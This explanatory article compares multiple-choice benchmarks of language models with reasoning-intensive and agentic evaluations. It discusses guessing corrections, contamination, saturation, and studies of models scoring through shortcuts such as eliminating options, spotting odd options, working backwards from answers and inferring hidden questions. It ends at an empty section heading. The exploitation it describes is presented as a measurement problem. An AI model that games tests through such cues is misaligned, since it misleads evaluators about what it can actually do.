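# Why reasoning-intensive evaluations are preferred to multiple-choice tests of AI models

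## What separates a multiple-choice test from a reasoning-intensive evaluation?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI companies, governments, funders and independent testers use benchmarks to compare models. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and write text in reply, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. For years the standard benchmark for them was the multiple-choice test. Many evaluators now prefer tasks that a model has to reason through and then answer in its own words, or carry out on a computer.

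In a multiple-choice test, the model picks its answer from options given with the question. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) defines such an item as a question plus a set of choices. One choice is correct, and the rest are distractors, plausible wrong answers meant to catch particular misunderstandings. In a reasoning-intensive evaluation, each task takes several dependent steps of thought or action, and the model must produce the answer itself.

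Suppose a tap runs into an empty 120-litre tank at 8 litres a minute. The tank has a crack halfway up its side, and once the water reaches the crack, the tank loses 2 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill?

(A) 12 minutes  (B) 15 minutes  (C) 17.5 minutes  (D) 20 minutes

Each distractor matches a mistake. Someone who forgets the crack gets 15, someone who assumes it leaks from the start gets 20, and someone who adds the leak to the tap gets 12. The intended solution is to add the time for the first 60 litres at 8 a minute (7.5 minutes) to the time for the other 60 at a net 6 a minute (10 minutes). But a solver can skip this calculation. The crack slows the filling for only part of the time, so the answer must lie between 15 and 20, and 17.5 is the only option in that range.

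Without the four options, the model has to come up with 17.5 itself, and the problem becomes a very modest reasoning-intensive task. An evaluator could go further and give the model a month of readings from the tank's water gauge, then ask it to find when the crack opened, work out how fast it leaks and write the repair order. That would be an agentic task, which the model carries out over many steps using tools such as a code interpreter.

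### Format, reasoning and length

The gauge task differs from the original question in three ways: the model produces its answer instead of choosing it, the task needs more reasoning, and the work takes longer. People often treat these differences as one when they argue about testing, but real benchmarks combine them in many ways.

GPQA is a multiple-choice test, but finding the right answer can take many steps of reasoning in physics. Experts wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not give away the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, spending more than half an hour per question on average with free use of the web. People who held or were working towards doctorates in the subject got 65%, or 74% after leaving out questions that the experts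 later judged flawed. Testers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

A test can drop the answer options and still mostly measure recall. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions without options, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A model can't work out that name by reasoning, so it must have it stored. The test was still hard, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38% right. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions and used a language model to label them. The model classed 3.7% as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing information gathered in several steps, though labels from a model make these figures approximate.

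HLE-Diamond is a newer set of 1,000 questions, all with open answers. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

The length of a task is also separate from how much reasoning it requires. In AA-Briefcase, the same firm's test of office work, a model may take up to 500 turns on one task. But copying figures from three hundred emails into a spreadsheet takes hundreds of steps and hardly any thought, while a short proof may take a lot of thought. So when a model does well on a multiple-choice test and badly on an agentic one, the lack of answer options is only one possible explanation, and the length of the tasks is another.

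### What a score contains

To score a model, a tester sends it each question with a prompt, the instructions on how to answer. A program then pulls the answer out of the reply, checks it against the key and gives one point or none. The usual headline figure, which testers call pass@1, is the average over all attempts:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

where pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise, and k counts every attempt, including repeats of the same question.

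On a multiple-choice test, some points come from luck. A model that knows a share s of the answers and guesses blindly among m options on the rest scores s + (1 − s)/m on average. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, a four-option test, when the benchmark came out. A model could get the same score by knowing about 19% of the answers and guessing the others. This correction is rough because real models do not guess evenly, but a score of 25% on such a test is no better than blind guessing.

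Scores also depend on the test settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got a mean of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in settings and added that testers often do not report which prompt they used.

One test setting is whether the model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Models can do this on a multiple-choice test, and Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) lists it among the methods that raise scores but that only some laboratories use. A multiple-choice test can therefore draw out plenty of reasoning, but only the final letter is scored.

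Whether a test score means anything depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy illustrated this term from psychology with an interviewer who gauges well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. An unhappy person may claim to be satisfied because that is the respectable answer, and so get a high score for well-being. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles on benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

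Anthropic tested its models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes on which a score of 0 means no bias. Some models scored 0, which pleased the staff until a colleague who had helped build BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Anthropic compares it to students seeing the questions before the exam. Balepur and colleagues cite a finding that 45% of the test questions in RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, were in GPT-3's training data.

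A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest that seems achievable. GPQA Diamond is now saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%, the same model at another effort setting second at 96.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash third at 95.3%. The gap between first and third is about two of the test's 198 questions.

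Free-answer tests have both problems. Wei and colleagues wrote the free-answer test SimpleQA because two older ones, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had become too easy for models.

### How the format took over

Balepur and colleagues trace the multiple-choice question to 1914 and the Kansas Silent Reading Test, which Frederick Kelly proposed as an efficient way to measure how well pupils understood what they read. In 1917 Robert Yerkes used the format at scale in the US Army's Alpha and Beta intelligence tests. Marking by hand remained the bottleneck until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on machines that scored the papers. After that the format spread to schools, college admissions and driving permits. (It did not win everywhere. France's baccalauréat still relies on long essays.)

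AI researchers began by borrowing questions from human exams. MCTest, released in 2013, was a set of fictional stories with multiple-choice questions, written to test machine reading. MMLU followed in 2020. It covered 57 subjects, from mathematics to history to law, and gave a single overall accuracy figure, which became the standard number for laboratories to quote. Testers used to have a model rate each option separately and then took the one with the highest rating. In 2023 Robinson and Wingate showed that models could instead answer when given the question and all the options together in the prompt, as on a human exam paper.

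AI developers liked the format for much the same reasons as the Army had. Marking is instant, costs almost nothing and leaves little to argue about, because the reply either matches the key or does not. Free answers have to be read and judged. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how their employer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, graded such answers. Having experts grade every response was too slow and expensive, so the institute wrote marking guidance for each question, had a language model apply it, and checked the results against expert grades on a smaller sample.

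By the early 2020s, multiple choice made up a large part of what developers and leaderboards reported. Balepur and colleagues count it as 32% of the tasks in HELM, Stanford University's broad test suite, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. By contrast, they estimate that 7.2% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations called for judging something that already existed (4.3% asked for an evaluation and 2.9% for a comparison). Nearly all the rest were for new text, such as code, prose or an explanation. Even the 7.2% overstates how much use resembles a multiple-choice test, because a person who asks for an opinion on an essay doesn't give the model four options to pick from.

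The mismatch is only a weak reason to doubt multiple-choice tests, because a test can look nothing like a job and still predict who will do it well. Balepur and colleagues also argue that recognising a good answer and producing one are separate skills, and that language models are inconsistent between the two.

### The calls for something else

In a 2023 post, Anthropic questioned the reliability of "the supposedly simple multiple-choice evaluation". Besides contamination and uneven methods, it complained that MMLU contained mislabelled and unanswerable questions, and that a change as small as writing (1) for (A) could move accuracy by about 5%. Anthropic also criticized the alternatives. It found comparisons by paid human raters slow and costly, and called expert probing for dangerous uses "more art than science".

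In July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outsiders to build new evaluations because the existing landscape "is limited", as quoted by The Stack. According to AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024), the company said that too many evaluations used only multiple choice, and it asked for practical tasks, answers graded by models, and trials with human participants. It also warned that tests too often end up measuring memorisation. However, Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for developers who build on its models, still lists multiple choice as one way to automate grading and advises them to put volume before quality.

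Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that the UK institute relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice, because people use chatbots that way and because a model cannot reach the answer by ruling out wrong options. They also want the questions to be original, so that a score reflects reasoning about a new situation rather than retrieval. The answers are still short, typically 100 to 400 words. For a full assessment, the institute adds longer tasks or randomised trials, which it treats as different kinds of test.

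Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, cared most about what a model can get done. When it invited proposals in November 2023, it complained that most benchmarks measured how accurately a chatbot answers self-contained questions rather than how well an AI agent pursues an open-ended goal. It ruled out new benchmarks in the style of MMLU. But it also ruled out ones in the style of MATH, a set of competition problems that require reasoning and have no answer options, unless applicants tested an agent on them. It awarded $25 million in grants before closing the call. Its second call, in 2025, asked for tasks that would take leading human experts days.

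The testing firm Artificial Analysis has also moved away from multiple choice. In September 2026 it removed GPQA Diamond from the index it uses to rank models and added long office tasks and questions about lengthy professional documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November none of the nine tests in the index was multiple choice. The firm still runs two multiple-choice tests outside the index, one for languages other than English and one for questions with images.

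## How can a model choose the right option without solving the problem?

A multiple-choice test scores only the final letter, so a model earns the same point whether or not it solved the problem. A model could answer the tank question without solving it, because 17.5 minutes was the only option in the possible range. On other questions, a model can guess, rule out bad options, try each option in turn, pick the one that looks different, or infer the question from the options. Researchers disagree about how much these methods inflate scores and whether all of them count as cheating.

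### Guessing and elimination

If a model can solve 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses blindly on the other 40%, it will get about a quarter of those right, which raises its score to about 70%.

Now suppose the model can rule out some of the wrong options on questions it can't solve. When asked for the capital of Australia, with Canberra, Sydney, Auckland and Jakarta as the options, it may be unable to choose between the two Australian cities but still rule out the cities in New Zealand and Indonesia. If it rules out two distractors on every unsolved question and guesses between the other two options, it gets half of the 40% right and scores 80%. The formula for a blind guesser's score, s + (1 − s)/m, still works if m counts only the options left after elimination.

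There is a standard correction for guessing. With k options per question,

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that only guesses gets 0 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. For the model that scores 70% by guessing blindly when it can't solve a question, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, which is the share it actually solved. For the model that eliminates options first and scores 80%, it gives (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73, which is 13 points too high. The correction works only if a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among all k options, which a model that eliminates some of them doesn't do. The table shows a model that always solves 60% of the questions, at different levels of elimination.

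| Distractors ruled out on each unsolved question | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

The corrected scores can rank two models in the wrong order. A model that solves 65% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest has a corrected score of 65%, lower than the 73% of a model that solves fewer questions but eliminates wrong options well.

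Elimination only helps if the model keeps the right option. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) uses a scoring rule that accounts for this. A model that accepts c options as possibly true gets 1/c of a point if the right one is among them and nothing if it isn't. If it rejects all four, it gets 0.25 points, the expected score of a blind guess.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) tests how much real models gain from weak distractors by pooling the options of several questions. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, it combines all 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asks the model to match each question with its answer. This should not lower the score of a model that recognises the right answer, but a model that succeeded only because a question's three distractors were weak now faces 19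 alternatives, many of them plausible.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in the study, fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. A blind guess succeeds less often among 20 options than among four, but by the guessing formula this accounts for only about 8 of the 24 points Qwen lost. The longer list itself did not confuse the models. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the distractors with correct answers to questions about other passages, every model they tested on QuALITY scored at least as well as on the ordinary test.

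So elimination raised the weaker models' scores much more than the strongest model's. But even the strongest model lost 7.5 points on GPQA, where the questions are much harder for it. These models answered with little or no written reasoning, so the gaps might be different for models that think at length.

### Working backwards from the options

Which number x satisfies x³ − 4x = 15?

(A) 1  (B) 2  (C) 3  (D) 5

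Solving a cubic equation takes some algebra, but here a model only has to substitute each option for x. Three gives 27 − 12 = 15, so the answer is C. A model with no method for solving cubic equations could answer this question correctly every time.

The options also let a model catch its own mistakes. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) noticed that models usually start by solving the question without using the options. If a model's result isn't on the list, it tries again or goes through the options one at a time.

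The paper reproduces a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy (roughly, disorder) when nitrogen doubles its volume in an idealised, reversible expansion. The answer is 0, because the gas gains as much entropy as its surroundings lose. When Google's Gemma 3 27B model saw the question without options, it calculated the gain for the gas alone and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. That number isn't among the ten options, so a model that makes this mistake during the test has a reason to recheck its work. An engineer asking the same question wouldn't supply options, so the model would give them the wrong number.

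### Spotting the odd one out

A model could also answer the nitrogen question without any physics, by picking the option that looks different from the rest. Nine of the ten options end in "J/K", the unit of entropy, and the right answer is just 0. In a biology question from the same test, the right option is a list of six cell parts and is much longer than the other nine. *Artifacts or Abduction* describes a hypothetical maths question with three odd numbers and one even number as options, where a model might pick the even number just because it is different.

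Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed how well such tricks work on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In its original multiple-choice version, each question had one right answer and several wrong ones, and many of the wrong ones paraphrased each other. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana. They mean the same thing and only one option can be right, so both must be wrong.

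*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) combined this rule with picking the odd one out. On a sample of 256 questions, the two rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden, though Turner later called that a slight overestimate. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, it scored about 67%. Random guessing would have scored 22%, and GPT-4, which could see the questions, scored 60% at its release.

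TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that has only two options per question, one true and one false. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* argues that models had not exploited the old version much, because capable models should have done better on it if the extra options had helped them narrow down the answer. Nearly all of them did better on the new version.

This is weak evidence, because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 80% with two options. With five options it would score 68%, or 73% if it could always narrow them to three by spotting paraphrases. A model could therefore spot paraphrases every time and still score higher on the two-option version.

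The new version has its own cues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of each answer's wording, such as its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. The classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly because the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often "no", but a model could learn to choose "no" answers without any information about the myth.

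### What models can do with the question hidden

All these tricks show up in choices-only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it sees the options but not the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues gave four language models the options from three well-known tests, along with a few solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Meta's LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a four-option test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

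Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the right option from the options alone, and tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The last column of the table applies the correction for guessing, which makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare.

| Test | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (the two-option version) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
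| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, intended to stop models from choosing the right answer from the options alone. When models merely received the options in a prompt, they did so less often on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning, however, they did so more often, at 93% on GoldenSwag against 87% on HellaSwag. People wrote SuperGPQA, a much larger relative of GPQA, with help from language models. MMMU-Pro has questions about images, and the model saw neither the image nor the question.

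MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra distractors. This made blind guessing harder, but the corrected choices-only accuracy rose from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro. The two tests don't have identical questions, so the distractors may not account for the whole rise. They could plausibly contribute to it, because if people write the right answers and a model writes many of the wrong ones, the two groups can differ in style, and a classifier can learn the difference without knowing the subject. HellaSwag also combines human answers with machine-written distractors, and it had the highest choices-only accuracy of the three tests in *Artifacts or Abduction*.

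Mixed authorship can't be the only cause, however. YourBench has a language model write the question and every option, and the fine-tuned model still reached 61% on its imitation of MMLU. Some machine-written distractors are also bad. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to check test questions for flaws, and found implausible distractors in 17% of the MMLU-Pro questions sampled, against 7% for MMLU. It also found more than one correct option in 22% of the MMLU-Pro sample, against 10% for MMLU. In one MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes, the right answer is "zero" and one of the distractors is "does not change". This second flaw lowers a good model's score rather than raising it.

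### Could exploit or does exploit

The fine-tuned Qwen model had thousands of examples to learn from and could score only by using cues in the options. A model taking the test normally also sees the question and may not need those cues. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. Chandak and colleagues accept this point. Their figures show how many questions a model could answer from the options alone, not how many points on a published score came from doing so.

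Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested what models do when they can see the question. They searched six commonsense tests for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun right for one and the rain right for the other. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets one of the two wrong, so it can't score above 50% overall.

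They built a set of 820 such questions and ranked 12 models on it. The order was almost the same as on the original tests, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. No model fell sharply, as it would have if it had relied on the options much more than the others did. But the ranking would also have held if every model had relied on the options equally. The models were also from 2023 and early 2024, and much weaker than current ones.

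Newer models can answer far more questions from the options alone, even without special training. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges and tried to remove those that a model could answer without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was shown only the options for each question, eight times in shuffled order, and Ovcharov removed the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from chance. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

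Most models could not choose the right option blind. Many favour one letter, which can be mistaken for insight. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% blind because it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions. After Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone, only four of the 18 models, all among the more capable ones, kept a sizeable advantage.

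One question in the exam asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code will recognise the phrase with "minor", even without seeing the question. The strong models may be doing something similar. Ovcharov found no sign that their scores came from memorising the exam, which was public. When he hid a distractor and asked the models to reproduce it, Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, and it was no better at answering those questions blind than the others.

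Ovcharov ran the same test on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to numbered statements in the question. These options have no legal content when the question is hidden, and GPT-5.6 scored 23% on them, no better than chance.

### Inferring the hidden question

Suppose a model sees only the options for a question: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and pick the soda can for that reason. Both methods give the same answer, but the second requires knowing what people can recycle.

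Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried to find out which of these things models do. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a test of school science, and told the models to use any strategy. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC when it saw only the answer options. Letting models reason before they answered significantly improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test when they saw only the options, and in 25 when they also saw the question.

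The researchers then read 180 of the written chains of thought on ARC, half from right answers and half from wrong ones, and found five strategies:

- The model recalled a fact that matched an option. In one case, "need energy to survive" stood out as true of all living things.
- It eliminated options that were false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass.
- It looked for patterns, for instance that three of the options were non-renewable resources.
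- It guessed the missing question and answered that.
- It used a shallow cue. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

Only the last of these needs no knowledge of science. On ARC, shallow cues were also more common when the model got the answer wrong, but the researchers found no clear difference on MMLU. When a model guessed the missing question and then picked the right option, its guess usually had the same meaning as the real question (83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU). When it picked the wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

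A model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer, so Balepur and colleagues call reasoning traces "soft evidence", but they also checked the traces in several ways. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked. When the researchers planted a cue, such as a second copy of the right option, the models either mentioned it or changed their answer.

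One question gives more direct evidence. It asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, the correct answer, because the other objects belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, an equally good answer that does belong in a kitchen, and Gemini wrongly picked the glass bottle.

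When the question was visible, models still used shallow cues on the same ARC and MMLU questions, but usually as a check after solving the problem. For example, on a question about how fast a turtle moves, one model's output included the remark that some of the speeds were too high for a turtle.

### How much of a score is at stake

If inferring the question from the options is legitimate, choices-only accuracy overstates the problem. *BenchMarker* (Balepur et al.) counts a question as having a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, pick the right option without seeing the question and the question they infer is not the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models picked the right option without the question 83% of the time, but only 6% of questions met this stricter definition. (The fine-tuned Qwen model's identical 83% score comes from a different experiment.) The share of questions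 that met the definition was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and 31% for HellaSwag.

The 6% figure is probably too low. The same study found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, so a model that "infers" one of them may be remembering it, and the method would count that as harmless. The language model that compared the inferred questions with the real ones also agreed with human judges only 82% of the time. But even a figure several times higher would be far below 83%.

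Shortcuts also seem to have little effect on the ranking of strong models. When Balepur and colleagues removed every question with a shortcut from their 12 tests, the ten models they compared stayed in the same order. Rankings are less reliable for weaker models with similar scores. In the pooling experiment by Eltahir and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b beat Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points on the ordinary version of QuALITY but lost to it by 2 points on the pooled version.

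The objection is stronger when a score is read as the share of problems a model can solve. Elimination and inferring the question both take knowledge, but that hardly matters here, because they work only when the right answer is among the options. A model that recognizes "minor everyday transactions" as the language of the civil code knows some law, but a parent who asks what a 13-year-old may legally buy won't have supplied that phrase.

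## What happens to scores when the options are reordered, hidden or removed?

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the options by changing only the options and keeping the question the same. They have shuffled the options, withheld them until the model had finished reasoning, and removed them. Shuffling shouldn't change the score of a model that knows the answers. Removing the options should lower nearly every score, if only because the model can no longer pick the right one by guessing, so the size of the drop is the important result.

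### Changing the order and the labels

A few years ago, shuffling the answer options mattered a great deal. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran 11 open models on more than 20 variants of MMLU, most of which differed from the original only in minor formatting. Some models moved by up to eight places in the ranking.

In one set of variants, the right answer had the same letter in every question. Meta's Llama 2 7B came last of the 11 models on the ordinary test, with 42%. It scored 66% and narrowly came first when the answer was always A, but scored only 23%, slightly below chance, when it was always D. The model evidently tended to choose A whatever the question. The score of Yi-34B, the best model on the ordinary test, varied less, from 66% to 78%.

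No real test puts every correct answer under the same letter, so these figures show the bias at its most extreme. But ordinary shuffling also changed the ranking. On three subjects where the researchers had made sure the order of the options didn't matter (no "all of the above"), Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth. The fall in rank exaggerates the change, since only 7 points separated third place from ninth after the shuffle.

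Replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols such as œ and § lowered every model's accuracy. This was a more drastic change than Anthropic's switch from (A) to (1). The models' ranking stayed nearly the same when the researchers removed the subject's name from the instructions or used worked examples from a different subject.

The models in the 2024 study wrote no reasoning before they answered. The testing software took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability of coming next in the text. With this method, a slight bias towards A can decide the answer to any question on which the model is unsure. Such a bias has less effect when the model works out an answer first.

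Reasoning models still show some position bias. The news site NeuronFeed describes an experiment in which researchers cut off models' chains of thought at different points and had the models continue from there. With a small 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 16% of continuations from early points drifted to the position the model favoured, compared with 32% from late points. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no bias overall, but some appeared in the longest quarter of its chains of thought. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about medical tests. Models now score close to human level on these tests, which has led to claims that they are ready for the clinic, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to competence if a model changes its answer when the question changes only slightly.

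### Showing the options one at a time

On ARC, the school science test, testers long kept using the older method, in which the model rates each option separately without being shown the others.

One ARC question asks which of several things most likely has the greatest mass, and one of the options is a puppy. That answer is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if one of them is a horse, so a model that sees only "puppy" can't tell whether it is correct. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) used GPT-4o to sort the questions and found that 31% of those in ARC Challenge, the harder half of the test, were hardly answerable without the other options. Llama 3.1 70B's score on ARC Challenge rose from 64% when it saw each option separately to 93% when it saw them all together.

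Several developers had already switched methods without saying so. Meta reported 57% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 93% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 36 points. Borchmann tested both models with each method, compared the results with Meta's figures, and concluded that Meta had shown the options one at a time to the older model and all together to the newer one. With the options shown together, the models scored 80% and 91%, so about two thirds of the apparent gain came from the change of method.

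The same switch raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on OpenBookQA, another science test, from 48% to 89%. The older method had made the test seem far from solved, but after the switch the best model Borchmann tried, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored 96%, above the human score of 92%.

Borchmann considers the higher scores the fair ones, because people taking an exam also see all the options. Some questions make no sense without their options, so a higher score when the options are shown doesn't prove that the model exploits them. The effect persists in newer models. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found that models do better on text-continuation tasks when each option is rated separately, and better on tasks that require comparing the options when all of them are shown together.

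### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, kept the questions the same and varied what the model saw and when. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, among them MMLU, GPQA Diamond and the maths set MATH. Some were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought every time. The main ways of presenting a question were these:

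- The model saw the options but not the question.
- It saw the question without options, reasoned, and wrote its own answer.
- It saw the question and the options together, reasoned, and picked one.
- It saw only the question and reasoned about it. Then it saw the options and had to pick a letter at once.
- It saw a set of options in which "No other option is correct" had replaced one of them.

To compare scores with and without options, the researchers needed questions that could be answered either way. They dropped any that referred to the options ("Which of the following...") and kept only those whose answers a simple program could grade. For the maths and programming tests that originally had no options, they used existing multiple-choice versions, whose wrong options came from incorrect answers by 60 open models.

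Models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. The difference was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, was an exception because it scored 77% without options and so could gain at most 23 points.

Part of any such gap is luck, so Raman and colleagues subtracted what a blind guesser would gain:

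E = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k

Here k is the number of options. If a model scores 90% on a four-option test and 60% on the same questions without options, E is 0.65 − 0.45, or 20 points. Even after the correction, nearly every model in the study did better with options.

A model might also make a small mistake, find that its result isn't among the options, and choose the closest one. This explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

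It made a large difference whether models reasoned before or after seeing the options. When they reasoned only beforehand, their multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for how well they answered the same questions without options. A tester could therefore keep the easy marking of a multiple-choice test and avoid much of the distortion by showing the options only after the model has reasoned. The study did not measure performance at a job.

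This is hard to do with reasoning models because most start reasoning again when the options appear. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning off, so Raman and colleagues could test them properly. By their measure, which leaves out what a model can get from the options alone, the Qwen3 models drew more on the options than any of the non-reasoning models.

### Taking away the right answer

The "No other option is correct" test checks whether a model needs to see the right answer among the options. On a four-option test, the phrase replaced the right option in a quarter of the questions and a wrong option in the others. A model that has solved the problem should choose the phrase when its answer is missing, while one that works by comparing options will tend to pick the most plausible wrong answer.

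Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower on this test, even though they had seen the question and reasoned about it first. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "No other option is correct" in 58% of the cases where that was the right answer and in only 6% of the cases where it was wrong, so the model wasn't simply attracted to the phrase. But in the other 42% of cases where it was the right answer, the model chose a false option. It presumably couldn't have answered some of those questions in any format, so the missing answer caused the error in at most 42% of cases.

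The results with the question hidden are harder to interpret. With only ordinary options shown, reasoning models beat the others by 12.6 points, but the new phrase cut this lead to 5.3. Part of the drop came from reasoning models choosing the phrase too often. They chose it 56% of the time, more than twice as often as it was right, and in their chains of thought they often treated the test as a trick question.

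Better distractors did not reliably fix the problem either. Without seeing the question, most models picked the right option less often on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than on MMLU. (Chandak and colleagues' model did better on MMLU-Pro, but it had been fine-tuned on thousands of examples.) Even so, the reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models gained from MMLU's.

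The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds the finding that the distractor a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. In the tank question, the 15-minute option is there to catch solvers who forget the crack. But a model that picks it may have made some other mistake, got a number that wasn't on the list and chosen 15 instead. In that case, a developer who trained it on problems about leaks would not be correcting the actual mistake.

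### Grading answers without options

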